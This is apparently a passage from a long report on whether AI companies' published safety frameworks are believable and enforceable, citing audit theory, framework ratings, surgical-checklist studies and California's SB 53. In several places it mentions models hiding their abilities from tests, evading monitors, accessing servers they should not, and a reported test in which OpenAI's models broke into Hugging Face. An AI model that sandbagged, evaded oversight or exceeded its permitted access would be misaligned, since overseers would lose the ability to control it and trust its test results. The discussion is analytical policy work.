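A fantasy document fails because nobody could do what it describes, but a workable policy can also fail if staff ignore it. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explained how this happens without anyone setting out to cheat. Organisations adopt formal rules partly because outsiders expect them, and having the rules brings legitimacy, money and staff. But rules that please outsiders often fit badly with the daily work. Organisations cope by decoupling the two, keeping the policy on display while letting staff work as they think best. They avoid inspecting the work closely enough to expose the gap, and everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith.

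Alyeska had both problems. Recovering half the oil was unrealistic, and the company had stopped keeping a barge loaded, which was easy to do. The GAO reported that Alyeska had also disbanded its dedicated spill team in 1981 and given the job to other employees as an extra duty.

If a company's practice has drifted from a sound policy, its managers need to enforce the policy. If the policy is a fantasy, enforcing it achieves little, and the company needs to find out what would work or stop the dangerous activity.

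Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) argues that audits, which seem the natural remedy for decoupling, often become rituals. Auditors can seldom inspect all the work, so they inspect the system of controls around it, checking whether a policy exists, whether the right person signed and whether the records are complete. The organisation then gets better at producing records, and the audit reassures people without showing whether the work is any good.

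An auditor checking OpenAI's Preparedness Framework could confirm that staff compiled a Capabilities Report and that the Safety Advisory Group met to discuss it, and still learn nothing about whether the tests would expose a model that was hiding its abilities. Power's criticism applies much less to auditors who rerun the tests themselves or call an unannounced drill. For example, anyone who had ordered Alyeska's barge to sea as a drill that March would have discovered the problem at the dock.

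### Why reassurance can be legitimate

Reassurance can still be honest. If a company's safeguards work, the public is better off knowing, because unfounded fear also leads to bad decisions. A careful company that kept quiet would look the same from outside as a careless one. Clarke doesn't reject planning, and Guillén notes that Clarke reviews several disasters in which realistic plans reduced the damage.

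The better defence of publishing a plan is that other people can check it. Alaska is a good test because officials there did check. In December 1977, a few months after oil began to flow, state official Randy Bayliss compared the equipment list in Alyeska's plan for the terminal with what was there, and found that 137 of the 170 items were broken or missing. In 1982 another official, Dan Lawn, wrote that the recovery rates in the plan were 80% too high, judging by everything the state had seen Alyeska do, but the state fully approved the plan the following January.

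The written plan partly worked as its defenders would hope, because it let officials find the weaknesses years before the spill. But Alyeska faced few consequences when they did. The Coast Guard told the GAO that it lacked the authority to decide what size of spill a company should plan for, ensure that the equipment existed, or have the plan tested. Openness helps when somebody can check a company's claims and the company faces consequences if it fails the check.

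### A condition for believing what companies publish

Economists call an action a signal if it reveals a quality that outsiders can't observe directly. It does so only when the action is harder to take for those who lack the quality than for those who have it.

Suppose that being believed is worth R to any company, careful or careless. Let C be the full cost to a careful company of publishing a safety document, and D the full cost to a careless one. Both costs include writing the document, proving its claims, and whatever the company can expect to lose if somebody finds it wanting. Publishing separates the careful from the careless only if

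C < R < D.

If both costs are below R, everyone publishes and outsiders learn nothing from the fact. If both are above R, nobody does.

An invented example shows how demanding this is. Suppose being believed is worth R = $100 million to a company, writing a document costs $2 million, and an inspection costs the company a further $10 million. Inspectors catch a careless company 60% of the time and wrongly fail a careful one 5% of the time. A company that fails loses all of R, plus any fine.

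| Arrangement | Cost to a careful company | Cost to a careless company | Who publishes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection, no fine | $2m | $2m | Both |
| No inspection, $60m fine for failing one | $2m | $2m | Both |
| Inspection, no fine | 2 + 10 + 5 = $17m | 2 + 10 + 60 = $72m | Both |
| Inspection, $60m fine | 17 + 3 = $20m | 72 + 36 = $108m | Only the careful |

A fine has no effect without inspection, because nobody is caught. Inspection alone is not enough here, since a careless company still has a 40% chance of escaping detection, which makes the attempt worthwhile on average. The fine has to exceed about $47 million to keep the careless company out. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which on these figures would raise the careless company's expected cost from $72 million to $72.6 million.

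The better inspectors are at catching careless companies, the smaller the fine needs to be. If they caught a careless company only 10% of the time, the fine would have to exceed $780 million. But too much checking can keep even the careful company from publishing, as it would if the inspection cost $95 million instead of $10 million and brought that company's costs to $105 million.

When a law such as SB 53 requires every large developer to publish a framework, outsiders can't distinguish one company from another by whether it has a framework, only by what the framework contains. A careless company can easily copy a sentence such as "we will apply appropriate safeguards", but promising to let a named outside laboratory rerun the dangerous-capability tests before every release would be much riskier for it, because it might fail them.

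This model assumes that careless companies know they are careless, but Clarke's planners may have believed in their plans. A company that believes in its plan expects to pass any inspection, so the threat of a fine does not deter it from publishing. The condition deters companies that know they are careless, but only an inspection can expose a plan that a company wrongly believes in, and only if the inspectors test whether the plan works.

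### Scoring the frameworks

Outsiders have no inspections to rely on for most AI frameworks, so researchers have scored what companies publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, is the most detailed attempt. It scores the 12 frameworks that companies had published after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit.

They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion has its own weight within one of four dimensions, and the four dimensions count equally. A company scores 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention it, 50% if the framework covers it moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% if the coverage could not be better. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored governance, another scored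 the other three dimensions, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency.

Anthropic came top with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI on 33%. Cohere came last with 8%.

| Dimension | What it covers | Median | Highest company score | Best of every company combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known risks, unknown risks, how harm could happen | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk is acceptable, and how to measure it | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 28% |
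| Risk treatment | Safeguards, and checks that they work | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who oversees, what outsiders learn | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 51% |

The last column shows how a company would score if it matched the best existing practice on every criterion. Stelling and colleagues calculated this by adding up the highest score any company achieved on each criterion. Such a company would score 51% overall, nearly three times the median. In governance it would score 75%, which weakens the claim that better commitments are impractical, at least in that area. Yet the median company scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit.

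A company that combined all the best practices would still score only 28% on risk analysis, so companies have little to copy from each other. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, which it could express as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. OpenAI, for example, promises to "sufficiently minimize" severe harm but doesn't say how much risk it would accept. Companies also scored almost zero on looking for kinds of danger that nobody has listed yet, although the technology keeps producing new ones.

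The researchers call their criteria aspirational and say that low scores, such as 34%, may be natural in such a young field. Clarke's work suggests a further doubt about what the scores mean, because the criteria come from industries that learned their methods through decades of accidents. The researchers themselves warn that AI may not allow such gradual learning. A perfect score would show that a company writes about risk as a good nuclear operator does, but it is still unclear whether those methods can control an advanced AI model.

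The scores also have more ordinary limits. SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, which then came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether they were generous to G42. They also finished before version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework came out, so the two highest scores are based on documents that no longer fully describe those companies' policies.

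### Grading the companies

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The indicators go beyond the companies' frameworks and cover six areas, including current harms, testing, governance and openness. The experts used evidence available up to 3 June from public sources and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the published grade is an average.

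| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The top four companies all got framework grades at least as good as their overall grades. The difference is small and the scale is rough, but it fits the panel's complaint that safety rhetoric outpaces behaviour. Meta is a clear case of decoupling. The experts considered its whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

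Both sets of raters put Anthropic first and OpenAI second. This agreement is weaker evidence than two independent ratings would be, because the Future of Life Institute divides its framework grade into the same four dimensions that SaferAI uses. Some of the institute's other indicators measure opinion more than practice, such as whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence.

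The raters disagree more about the lower-ranked companies. Meta beat Google DeepMind by 21% to 20% in the SaferAI scores because it made more explicit commitments about modelling threats and monitoring released models. AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that the other raters also counted research output and published model reports. Readers therefore get different answers about which company is safer, depending on whether the rater counted what companies promised or what they did.

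### What the scores leave out

A score based on what a company has published can understate or overstate what the company does. Z.ai had published no full framework by the summer of 2026, yet the Future of Life Institute's experts credited it with some meaningful incident-response infrastructure. Scoring may also encourage companies to write down more than they do, because adding a sentence about internal audit raises the score before the company has hired an auditor.

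A company may earn points for a bad process even when it describes that process honestly. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a company that sets clear capability thresholds, but sets them so high that a dangerous model would fall below them. It would still score well for having thresholds. A company can also commit to outside auditors and then choose ones with little expertise or independence, which is the worry Power raised. Without access to internal records, raters cannot tell whether a company is more or less careful than its published framework suggests.

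The July index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers. That same month, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. The grade covered how widely OpenAI looked for dangerous abilities, so readers could learn little from it about how securely OpenAI ran the tests. The incident alone does not prove the grade wrong, since a company that tests powerful models more has more chances for a test to go badly.

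### Promises kept, broken and rewritten

Raters come closer to measuring conduct when they check whether a company kept a specific promise. At the Seoul summit, for example, companies promised to publish a framework. By SaferAI's count, twelve did and six did not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Z.ai. Failing to keep a public promise that is so easy to keep probably reveals more than a difference of a few points between the scores of two published frameworks.

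*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments that leading developers first made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where 11 scored zero. The scores are based only on what companies disclosed, so a company that guards its weights well but doesn't say how could still score zero. A zero therefore means that outsiders had no evidence that the company kept its promise, which is weaker than evidence that the company broke it.

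A case from xAI provides firmer evidence. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the report that normally accompanies a release, although it had committed in its framework to share its test results. Grok 4's results on cyber tests also exceeded specific capability thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final framework, which xAI published in August, no longer included those thresholds.

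xAI can't be accused of breaking the rule under the final version, which no longer contained it. The leading companies have similarly retreated from their most demanding promise. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a dangerous limit.

Changing a policy can be sensible, because companies learn and a rule from 2023 may be wrong. Stelling and colleagues ask for a log of changes with reasons, so that outsiders can tell whether a change corrects a mistake or weakens a commitment. OpenAI has promised one for its Governance Framework. But a log does not restore what outsiders lost by relying on the old promise. If a company can rewrite a commitment just before it becomes burdensome, a careless company gives up almost nothing by making it, and its rivals, customers and regulators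 have little reason to believe it.

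## Building organisational routines

A safety framework can be useful inside a company even if no outsider believes it. Suppose an engineer notices on a Saturday night that a model under test has accessed a server it should not be able to access. If the incident-response plan names someone on duty, and that person has taken such calls before, the engineer can act within minutes. Otherwise she has to work out who is responsible, whether the problem is serious enough to wake anyone, and who is allowed to stop the test.

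Writing a plan makes managers assign roles and schedule reviews in advance, so safety staff need not argue for each review. Staff who follow the plan leave records that the next team can learn from. A plan also gives people a reason to practise together. Without one, practice may be the hardest part to arrange, because drills take busy engineers away from their work to prepare for an incident that may never happen.

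### Documents, shared habits and actions

Researchers who study organisations distinguish the general pattern of a routine from what people do on a given day. Feldman and Pentland, in *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change* (2003), called these the ostensive and performative aspects. The ostensive aspect is what people have in mind when they talk about, say, "the hiring process". The performative aspect consists of specific actions by specific people at specific times and places. People use the pattern to guide and explain what they do, and each performance either confirms the pattern or shifts it a little. Feldman and Pentland argued that routines can also help organisations change, whereas the older view was that routines only make them rigid.

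A written rule is distinct from both people's understanding of a routine and their behaviour. Slides by Feldman, D'Adderio and Salvato (2014), in *Dynamics of Organizational Routines*, group written rules with equipment as part of a routine's "material" aspect. An AI company's plan, its employees' understanding of the plan, and their behaviour during an incident can therefore all differ.

A plan might tell researchers to report suspicious model behaviour to a central team. After months of false alarms, the researchers might take this to mean checking with their manager first. If a model then behaves suspiciously one night while the manager is on a flight, a researcher might restart the run and make a note to mention it on Monday. An auditor who read only the plan would find nothing wrong with it. This gap between plan and practice resembles decoupling, in which an organisation keeps a policy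 on display to please outsiders, but here it grew out of the researchers' sensible response to the false alarms.

Staff can improve on a plan by departing from it, for instance by phoning a colleague at another company whom the plan does not mention. Whether a departure helps or harms, rewriting the plan does not by itself change how staff respond. Managers also need to change what staff expect to do, and then allow them to do it.

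### Eisenhower's maps

US President Dwight Eisenhower made the best-known argument for valuing planning above the plan itself. He told the National Defense Executive Reserve Conference on 14 November 1957 that "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything", according to the Eisenhower Library. He said he had heard the statement long before in the Army.

*Quote of the day from Ike* (Chemjobber, 2015) reproduces a story Eisenhower had just told to illustrate this point. Before the United States entered the First World War, officers at the Army's staff college at Leavenworth did their exercises on maps of Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne. Some young reformers thought it silly to study places where the Army was unlikely to fight, so they got maps of Leavenworth and Gettysburg. About two years later, American soldiers were fighting in Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne.

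Eisenhower concluded that an emergency is by definition unexpected, so it will not happen the way anyone has planned. He said the first step is to discard the plans, but that people who have not been planning cannot then start work, "intelligently at least", because they do not know the character of the problem.

Eisenhower's story supports "plans are worthless" better than it supports "planning is everything". The planners guessed wrong about where they would fight, but Eisenhower does not say how officers trained on the Gettysburg maps performed in France, or whether those who had studied the French maps did better. "Worthless" is also too strong for some parts of a plan. A prediction of how an AI model will misbehave may well be useless during an incident, but an up-to-date list of the credentials to revoke and the people who can revoke them should still help.

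If Eisenhower is right, it matters who writes the plan. Engineers who only sign a plan drafted by their company's lawyers learn little about the problem.

### The surgical checklist

Eisenhower's claim is hard to test in war. Surgery offers better evidence because hospitals perform enough operations to compare outcomes before and after adopting a written procedure.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports on the use of a 19-item World Health Organization checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in rural Tanzania. The surgical team goes through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Team members introduce themselves by name and role and confirm, for example, that they have the right patient and have given antibiotics on time. After the hospitals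 adopted the checklist, deaths fell by nearly half and complications by more than a third.

Many hospitals then adopted surgical safety checklists. From July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes over three months before and three months after each hospital introduced a checklist, and found no significant fall in deaths or complications.

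| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in Ontario |
| Before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 procedures |
| How the checklist arrived | Local leader, training, feedback on weak points, visits from the researchers | Public reporting of use, with no formal team training required |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65%, not significant |
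| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82%, not significant |
| Evidence of use | Staff took all six measured safety steps for 34.2% of patients before, 56.7% after | Hospitals reported at least 98% use after June 2010 |

Both studies compared results before and after without a control group, so other changes over the same period could have affected either result. Still, the Ontario study was far larger and should have detected an effect close to the size Haynes and colleagues found.

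One explanation is that Ontario's staff ticked off items without doing the checks. The hospitals measured their own compliance, and the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape doubted their near-perfect figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital that made the checklist mandatory, where staff fully completed it in only 39% of operations. The odds of death fell sharply, but only for those patients. Urbach and colleagues warn that this comparison overstates the checklist's benefit, since a team rushing to save a dying patient may be more likely to skip items.

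Training may also explain the difference. Haynes and colleagues required a local leader and support from management at each of their eight hospitals, none of which had held formal team briefings before. But 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals also used some special intervention or educational programme. They may have carried these out less well, but the study did not measure that.

More training does not guarantee fewer deaths. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, covers an American programme that combined team training, monitoring and coaching. Wound infections after bowel surgery there fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but the death rate changed little, from 0.9% to 1%.

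The original result may overstate the checklist's benefit. People often work more carefully when they know someone is studying them, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the operating room made no difference, but staff without an observer could still have known about the study. At one hospital in a high-income country, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, even though staff took all six measured steps for about 94% of patients both before and after they adopted the checklist. The new team briefings may have helped, or the cause may have been unrelated to the checklist.

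Ontario's hospitals still seem to have had room to become safer. About 61% of their operations were day cases, compared with roughly 10% in the eight-hospital study, but the death rate among Ontario's inpatients started at 1.71%, slightly above the overall rate in the eight hospitals. It fell only to 1.58%, which was again not a significant change.

Longwoods, a healthcare publisher, ran a response from doctors who had helped bring the checklist to Canada. They objected to the Ontario study's method and worried that the study would harm patients. They had a stake in the outcome, but they were right to resist the conclusion that checklists do nothing. The study's estimate is compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so a modest benefit is possible, but not the near-halving of deaths that made the checklist famous.

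### What a requirement can achieve

Ontario's policy was very effective at spreading the checklist. All 101 hospitals introduced one between June 2008 and September 2010, more than a third of them in a single month. The province then tracked how often staff used it, and hospitals reported using it in nearly all operations, but this measure did not cover whether nurses felt able to interrupt surgeons.

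California's SB 53 can do something similar for AI companies. The state can check that a developer has published a framework far more easily than whether staff behave differently because of it. The requirement can still be worth having, since a company with no framework has nothing to practise. But Ontario's experience is a reason not to expect much from the document when the law leaves the practice to each organisation.

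The comparison with surgical checklists probably makes AI frameworks look better than they are. Surgeons already knew that antibiotics given shortly before an incision prevent infections, so the checklist mainly served to ensure that someone gave them. An AI company that follows its framework perfectly may still rely on a test that a model can cheat or a monitor it can evade.

Urbach and colleagues compared more than 200,000 operations in their Ontario study. No one can run a similar study on AI companies, because serious AI incidents are still few and very different from each other. Evidence about these companies' routines has to come from what staff do between incidents.

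### Recurring work at AI companies

The frameworks create regular work. OpenAI produces Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports for its Safety Advisory Group, and Anthropic produces risk reports. Staff have to run the tests, write up the results and defend them to colleagues who may disagree. After several models, a company should have people who have done this many times.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with international risk-management standards. The companies gave the central role to different people. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided whether some measures were sufficient, then shared their plans with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some directors. Microsoft relied on executive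 officers, and Google on an AGI Safety Council.

The standards separate the managers who are accountable for a risk from the people who oversee them. Some frameworks suggest the same division. OpenAI's, for example, gives an oversight role to a committee of the company's board. The standards also stress giving risk management enough resources, but Ziosi and colleagues found that most frameworks were vague about resources or didn't mention them. This is a serious omission for building a routine, because a Responsible Scaling Officer needs engineers and computing time to check whether a model is dangerous, and both may be taken up with preparing its launch.

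Companies also rarely explain how they will check whether their system works well. Their frameworks usually provide for updates, whereas the standards call for organisations to keep making their systems more suitable, adequate and effective. A company could update its framework every year without checking whether the previous year's reviews caught anything.

### Records of missed steps

A company can learn where practice has drifted from the plan only if staff report it. Ziosi and colleagues found that Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had channels for reporting breaches of their frameworks. Microsoft also used its channel for serious incidents, while Anthropic referred separately to incident-reporting procedures. Collecting both breach and incident reports could be valuable, because a step that staff often skip may also be one that fails in an emergency.

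Anthropic disclosed some of its lapses in October 2024, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. It said staff had completed one set of tests three days late, and that it had been unclear where they should note changes to its provisional tests. It also thought standard techniques might have slightly improved the model's performance in some tests. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

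The three days matter little, though the admission shows that someone checked the dates against the policy. The weakness in the tests matters more, because a score that is too low can leave safeguards switched off. In both cases the public has only Anthropic's own judgement of how serious the lapse was.

Disclosures like this are hard to interpret because a company that reports three lapses may be more careful than one that reports none, which might not be looking. If critics treat every admission as a scandal, companies will stop making them, but a company could also admit to late paperwork and keep quiet about something worse. Outsiders would learn more from a list of lapses kept in the same format each year than from occasional admissions. With Grok 4, no admission was needed because anyone could see that xAI had published no model card.

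### Rehearsing the response

Testing models and writing reports give staff practice at deciding whether to release a model, but little practice at responding to an incident, when they may have to act within an hour and without a report.

Two kinds of exercise could fill the gap. In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through how each of them would respond to an invented incident. In a live drill, they carry out the response, for instance by stopping a real training run or withdrawing a model's access to the internet. A tabletop exercise takes few resources and can expose confusion about who is in charge, but only a live drill will show whether that person still has the right password.

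OpenAI promised in 2023 to run yearly drills, but that is not evidence that it held any, and the only evidence for Zhipu's live drill is the company's own statement. The rollback tests that Zhipu and xAI reported are useful, but they mainly test equipment. A working rollback switch may still go unused in an incident if each person on duty assumes that someone else has the authority to use it.

These claims are weak evidence that any laboratory has practised its whole response, from the first alert to a shutdown. A company could provide stronger evidence, without revealing anything useful to an attacker, by publishing the date of a drill, the general kind of incident, how long staff took to reach someone who could stop the model, and one thing they changed afterwards. The last detail would be the most convincing, because a realistic drill nearly always reveals something to fix.

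What a company learns from a rehearsal also depends on the scenario. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divide loss of control over an AI model into three degrees. "Deviation" causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control causes great damage that is hard to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. A company that rehearses only deviations might come to believe that revoking a few credentials is always enough, much as Alyeska's planners applied assumptions from small oil spills to a huge one.

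Stix and colleagues call for emergency response plans that are "easy-to-enact", and a drill is the obvious way to test this. They also warn that without an agreed definition of loss of control, people may raise the alarm over trivial events and miss early warnings of serious ones. Staff face the same difficulty during triage. Debating invented cases beforehand should help a team agree faster about a real one, even if it resembles none of them.

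Real disruptions also give staff some practice. The OpenAI engineers who moved Astra work to more secure systems will presumably do it faster next time. But if staff learn only from real events, they make their first attempt when mistakes do the most harm.

### When routines replace judgement

Critics of these procedures have a good argument that people who follow a routine often stop thinking about why it exists. A reviewer who has approved nine Capabilities Reports may skim the tenth, and staff who are rewarded for complete files will complete them even if they haven't reviewed the contents carefully. This makes an unusual incident more dangerous, because staff may force it into a familiar category and feel reassured once the form is complete. Ontario's hospitals, for example, reported almost perfect use of the surgical safety checklist over a period when researchers found no clear benefit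 from it.

Strict routines can leave room for judgement, according to research on high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work constantly but have surprisingly few accidents. In the 1980s, Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, where procedures cover almost everything and crews rehearse them repeatedly. They found that when the pace rose, whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions, often someone of low rank. Even the most junior sailor on deck could suspend flight operations without asking a superior, and would not be punished for a false alarm.

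On this view, routine frees people to notice anything unusual. A crew that does not have to think about where to stand can watch for loose bolts. Feldman and Pentland's account is consistent with this view, since they treat the people who perform a routine as able to adapt it.

The reply shows that procedure and judgement can coexist, but carriers had advantages that AI companies lack. Their crews launched and landed aircraft day after day and got quick, frequent feedback. An AI company might go months between serious incidents, and the next one may involve a model with new abilities. The researchers also chose organisations that already had good records, so it is hard to tell how much of the safety came from the habits they described.

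An AI company could still copy the rule about stopping work by letting any engineer halt a test run on suspicion and promising not to penalise false alarms. That promise would be hard to keep, because a halted run can waste computing time and delay a launch, and a manager who has lost a week to a false alarm will be tempted to ask who raised it. Staff will learn more about the company's policy in practice from how it treats the engineer who raised the alarm than from the promise.

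## Making companies answerable for what they publish

A published safety policy makes a company answerable only if somebody can show that the company broke it and can then do something about it. Similarly, a promise not to punish engineers who raise false alarms means little if nothing happens to a manager who breaks it.

### How a promise becomes a standard

Suppose a company publishes a rule that no model may run unattended inside the company until two named officers have signed its safety report. Outsiders can hold the company to the rule only if five conditions are met. The rule must make clear what counts as a violation. Someone must be able to check whether the officers signed. Someone must have the right to complain, a body must have the power to decide who is right, and the company must face consequences if it loses.

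A published promise may not make a company answerable if its wording is vague, outsiders can't check it, or breaking it has few consequences. A company that promises to wait "until appropriate review is complete" can comply by calling whatever it did appropriate. Even clear wording does little for outsiders if the signatures on the review are kept in a private file. Critics noticed that xAI hadn't published a model card for Grok 4, but most promises in frameworks concern work inside the company. In Alaska, officials had a precise plan from Alyeska and had counted the broken equipment, but the company still faced few consequences.

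If each of the five conditions held 80% of the time, independently of the others, a broken promise would lead to a consequence only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

Critics can sometimes use a published text to press a company without going to court. After the Hugging Face break-in, Fortune (2026) quoted Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, as saying that the model seemed to meet OpenAI's definition of Critical in cybersecurity. He asked whether OpenAI disputed this, and whether it would have Critical-standard safeguards in place before going further. About two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. The timing doesn't show that critics prompted the announcement, but Calvin could ask such specific questions only because OpenAI had published a definition.

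### What SB 53 makes enforceable

Until 2026, an American company that broke its own framework mainly risked its reputation. California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish their frameworks and follow them. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), this requirement applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before.

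The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) lists four grounds for a fine of up to $1 million per violation: failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a prohibited statement, and failing to comply with one's own framework. Only the state attorney general can bring such a case, so a member of the public who spots a breach can only complain.

Legislators had considered stronger versions of the law. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft describes required audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to allow time for enough auditors to become available. The final law does not require audits. Another analysis from the California Legislature shows that late amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and exempted misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. The amendments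 also replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models with confidential summaries sent to the state, so outsiders have little chance of noticing a breach before a model is released.

The remaining fine is small for companies of this size, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a framework. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue above $20 billion in 2025, and at that rate the company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. A court could still impose a larger total by counting many violations, for instance by treating a safeguard missing for 30 days as 30 violations.

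SB 53 also covers only some dangers. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in.

### Other laws that could apply

| Route | What the company must have done | Who can act | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Failed to publish or follow its framework, or misled people about it | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
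| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Broken similar duties | New York's attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Broken the duties on general-purpose models | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Federal law on deception | Misled consumers about something that mattered to them | Federal Trade Commission | Usually an order, with fines for breaking it |
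| Negligence | Harmed someone by failing to take reasonable care | The person harmed | Compensation, with no fixed limit |

Europe has the largest fines. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, which is 600 times the maximum fine under SB 53. But the Code of Practice is voluntary, so to fine a company the Commission has to show that it breached the AI Act itself. Following the Code is one way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026.

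Illinois has adopted an audit requirement, which addresses the problem that outsiders can't see what a company does. Its value will depend on what the auditors examine. If they only confirm that a company keeps a framework and holds its meetings, Michael Power's criticism of audits applies.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was treating broken promises in published privacy policies as deception years before AI frameworks existed. Facebook settled such a case in 2012 by accepting an order about its handling of users' data. The FTC generally can't fine a company for its first deceptive statement, so the penalty came only in 2019, when Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. Loose wording is also an obstacle, because courts often dismiss a claim such as "we take safety seriously" as puffery, meaning praise too vague for anyone to rely on.

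Federal scrutiny of AI companies increased after the Hugging Face break-in. In September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the incident, according to Axios. On 30 September, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. The FTC could seek a binding order against a company that broke a promise, while a senator can expose the broken promise but can't fine the company for it.

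In a negligence case, the victim can present a company's framework as evidence of what the company itself considered careful, and the company can present it as evidence that it took care. Judges don't have to accept common practice as good enough. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking radios that would have warned them of a storm, although few tugs carried radios at the time.

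A related claim, negligent undertaking, covers people who take on a protective task and do it carelessly. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes this claim, along with claims for negligence and defective design. Claimants can prove negligent undertaking by showing that someone relied on the protection. This may be difficult in a case about a safety framework, because the victim of a model's cyberattack has probably never read the company's framework.

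### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, OpenAI faced the first public allegation that it had broken the law. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI said in the system card that this was its first launch treated as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards", although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold.

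At the High capability level, the Preparedness Framework calls for protection against both criminal misuse and misbehaviour by the model itself. Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI as listing safety training, automated monitoring, trusted access for advanced capabilities, and enforcement that drew on threat intelligence. Most of these measures target human misuse.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI did not appear to have put in place the other kind of protection, safeguards designed to stop the model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group argued that the release might have been illegal because SB 53 required OpenAI to follow its own framework. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the lapse "especially embarrassing" because the law lets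 companies choose their own safety plan and change it as needed.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It argued that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. OpenAI conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified what it meant in the safety report published with the model.

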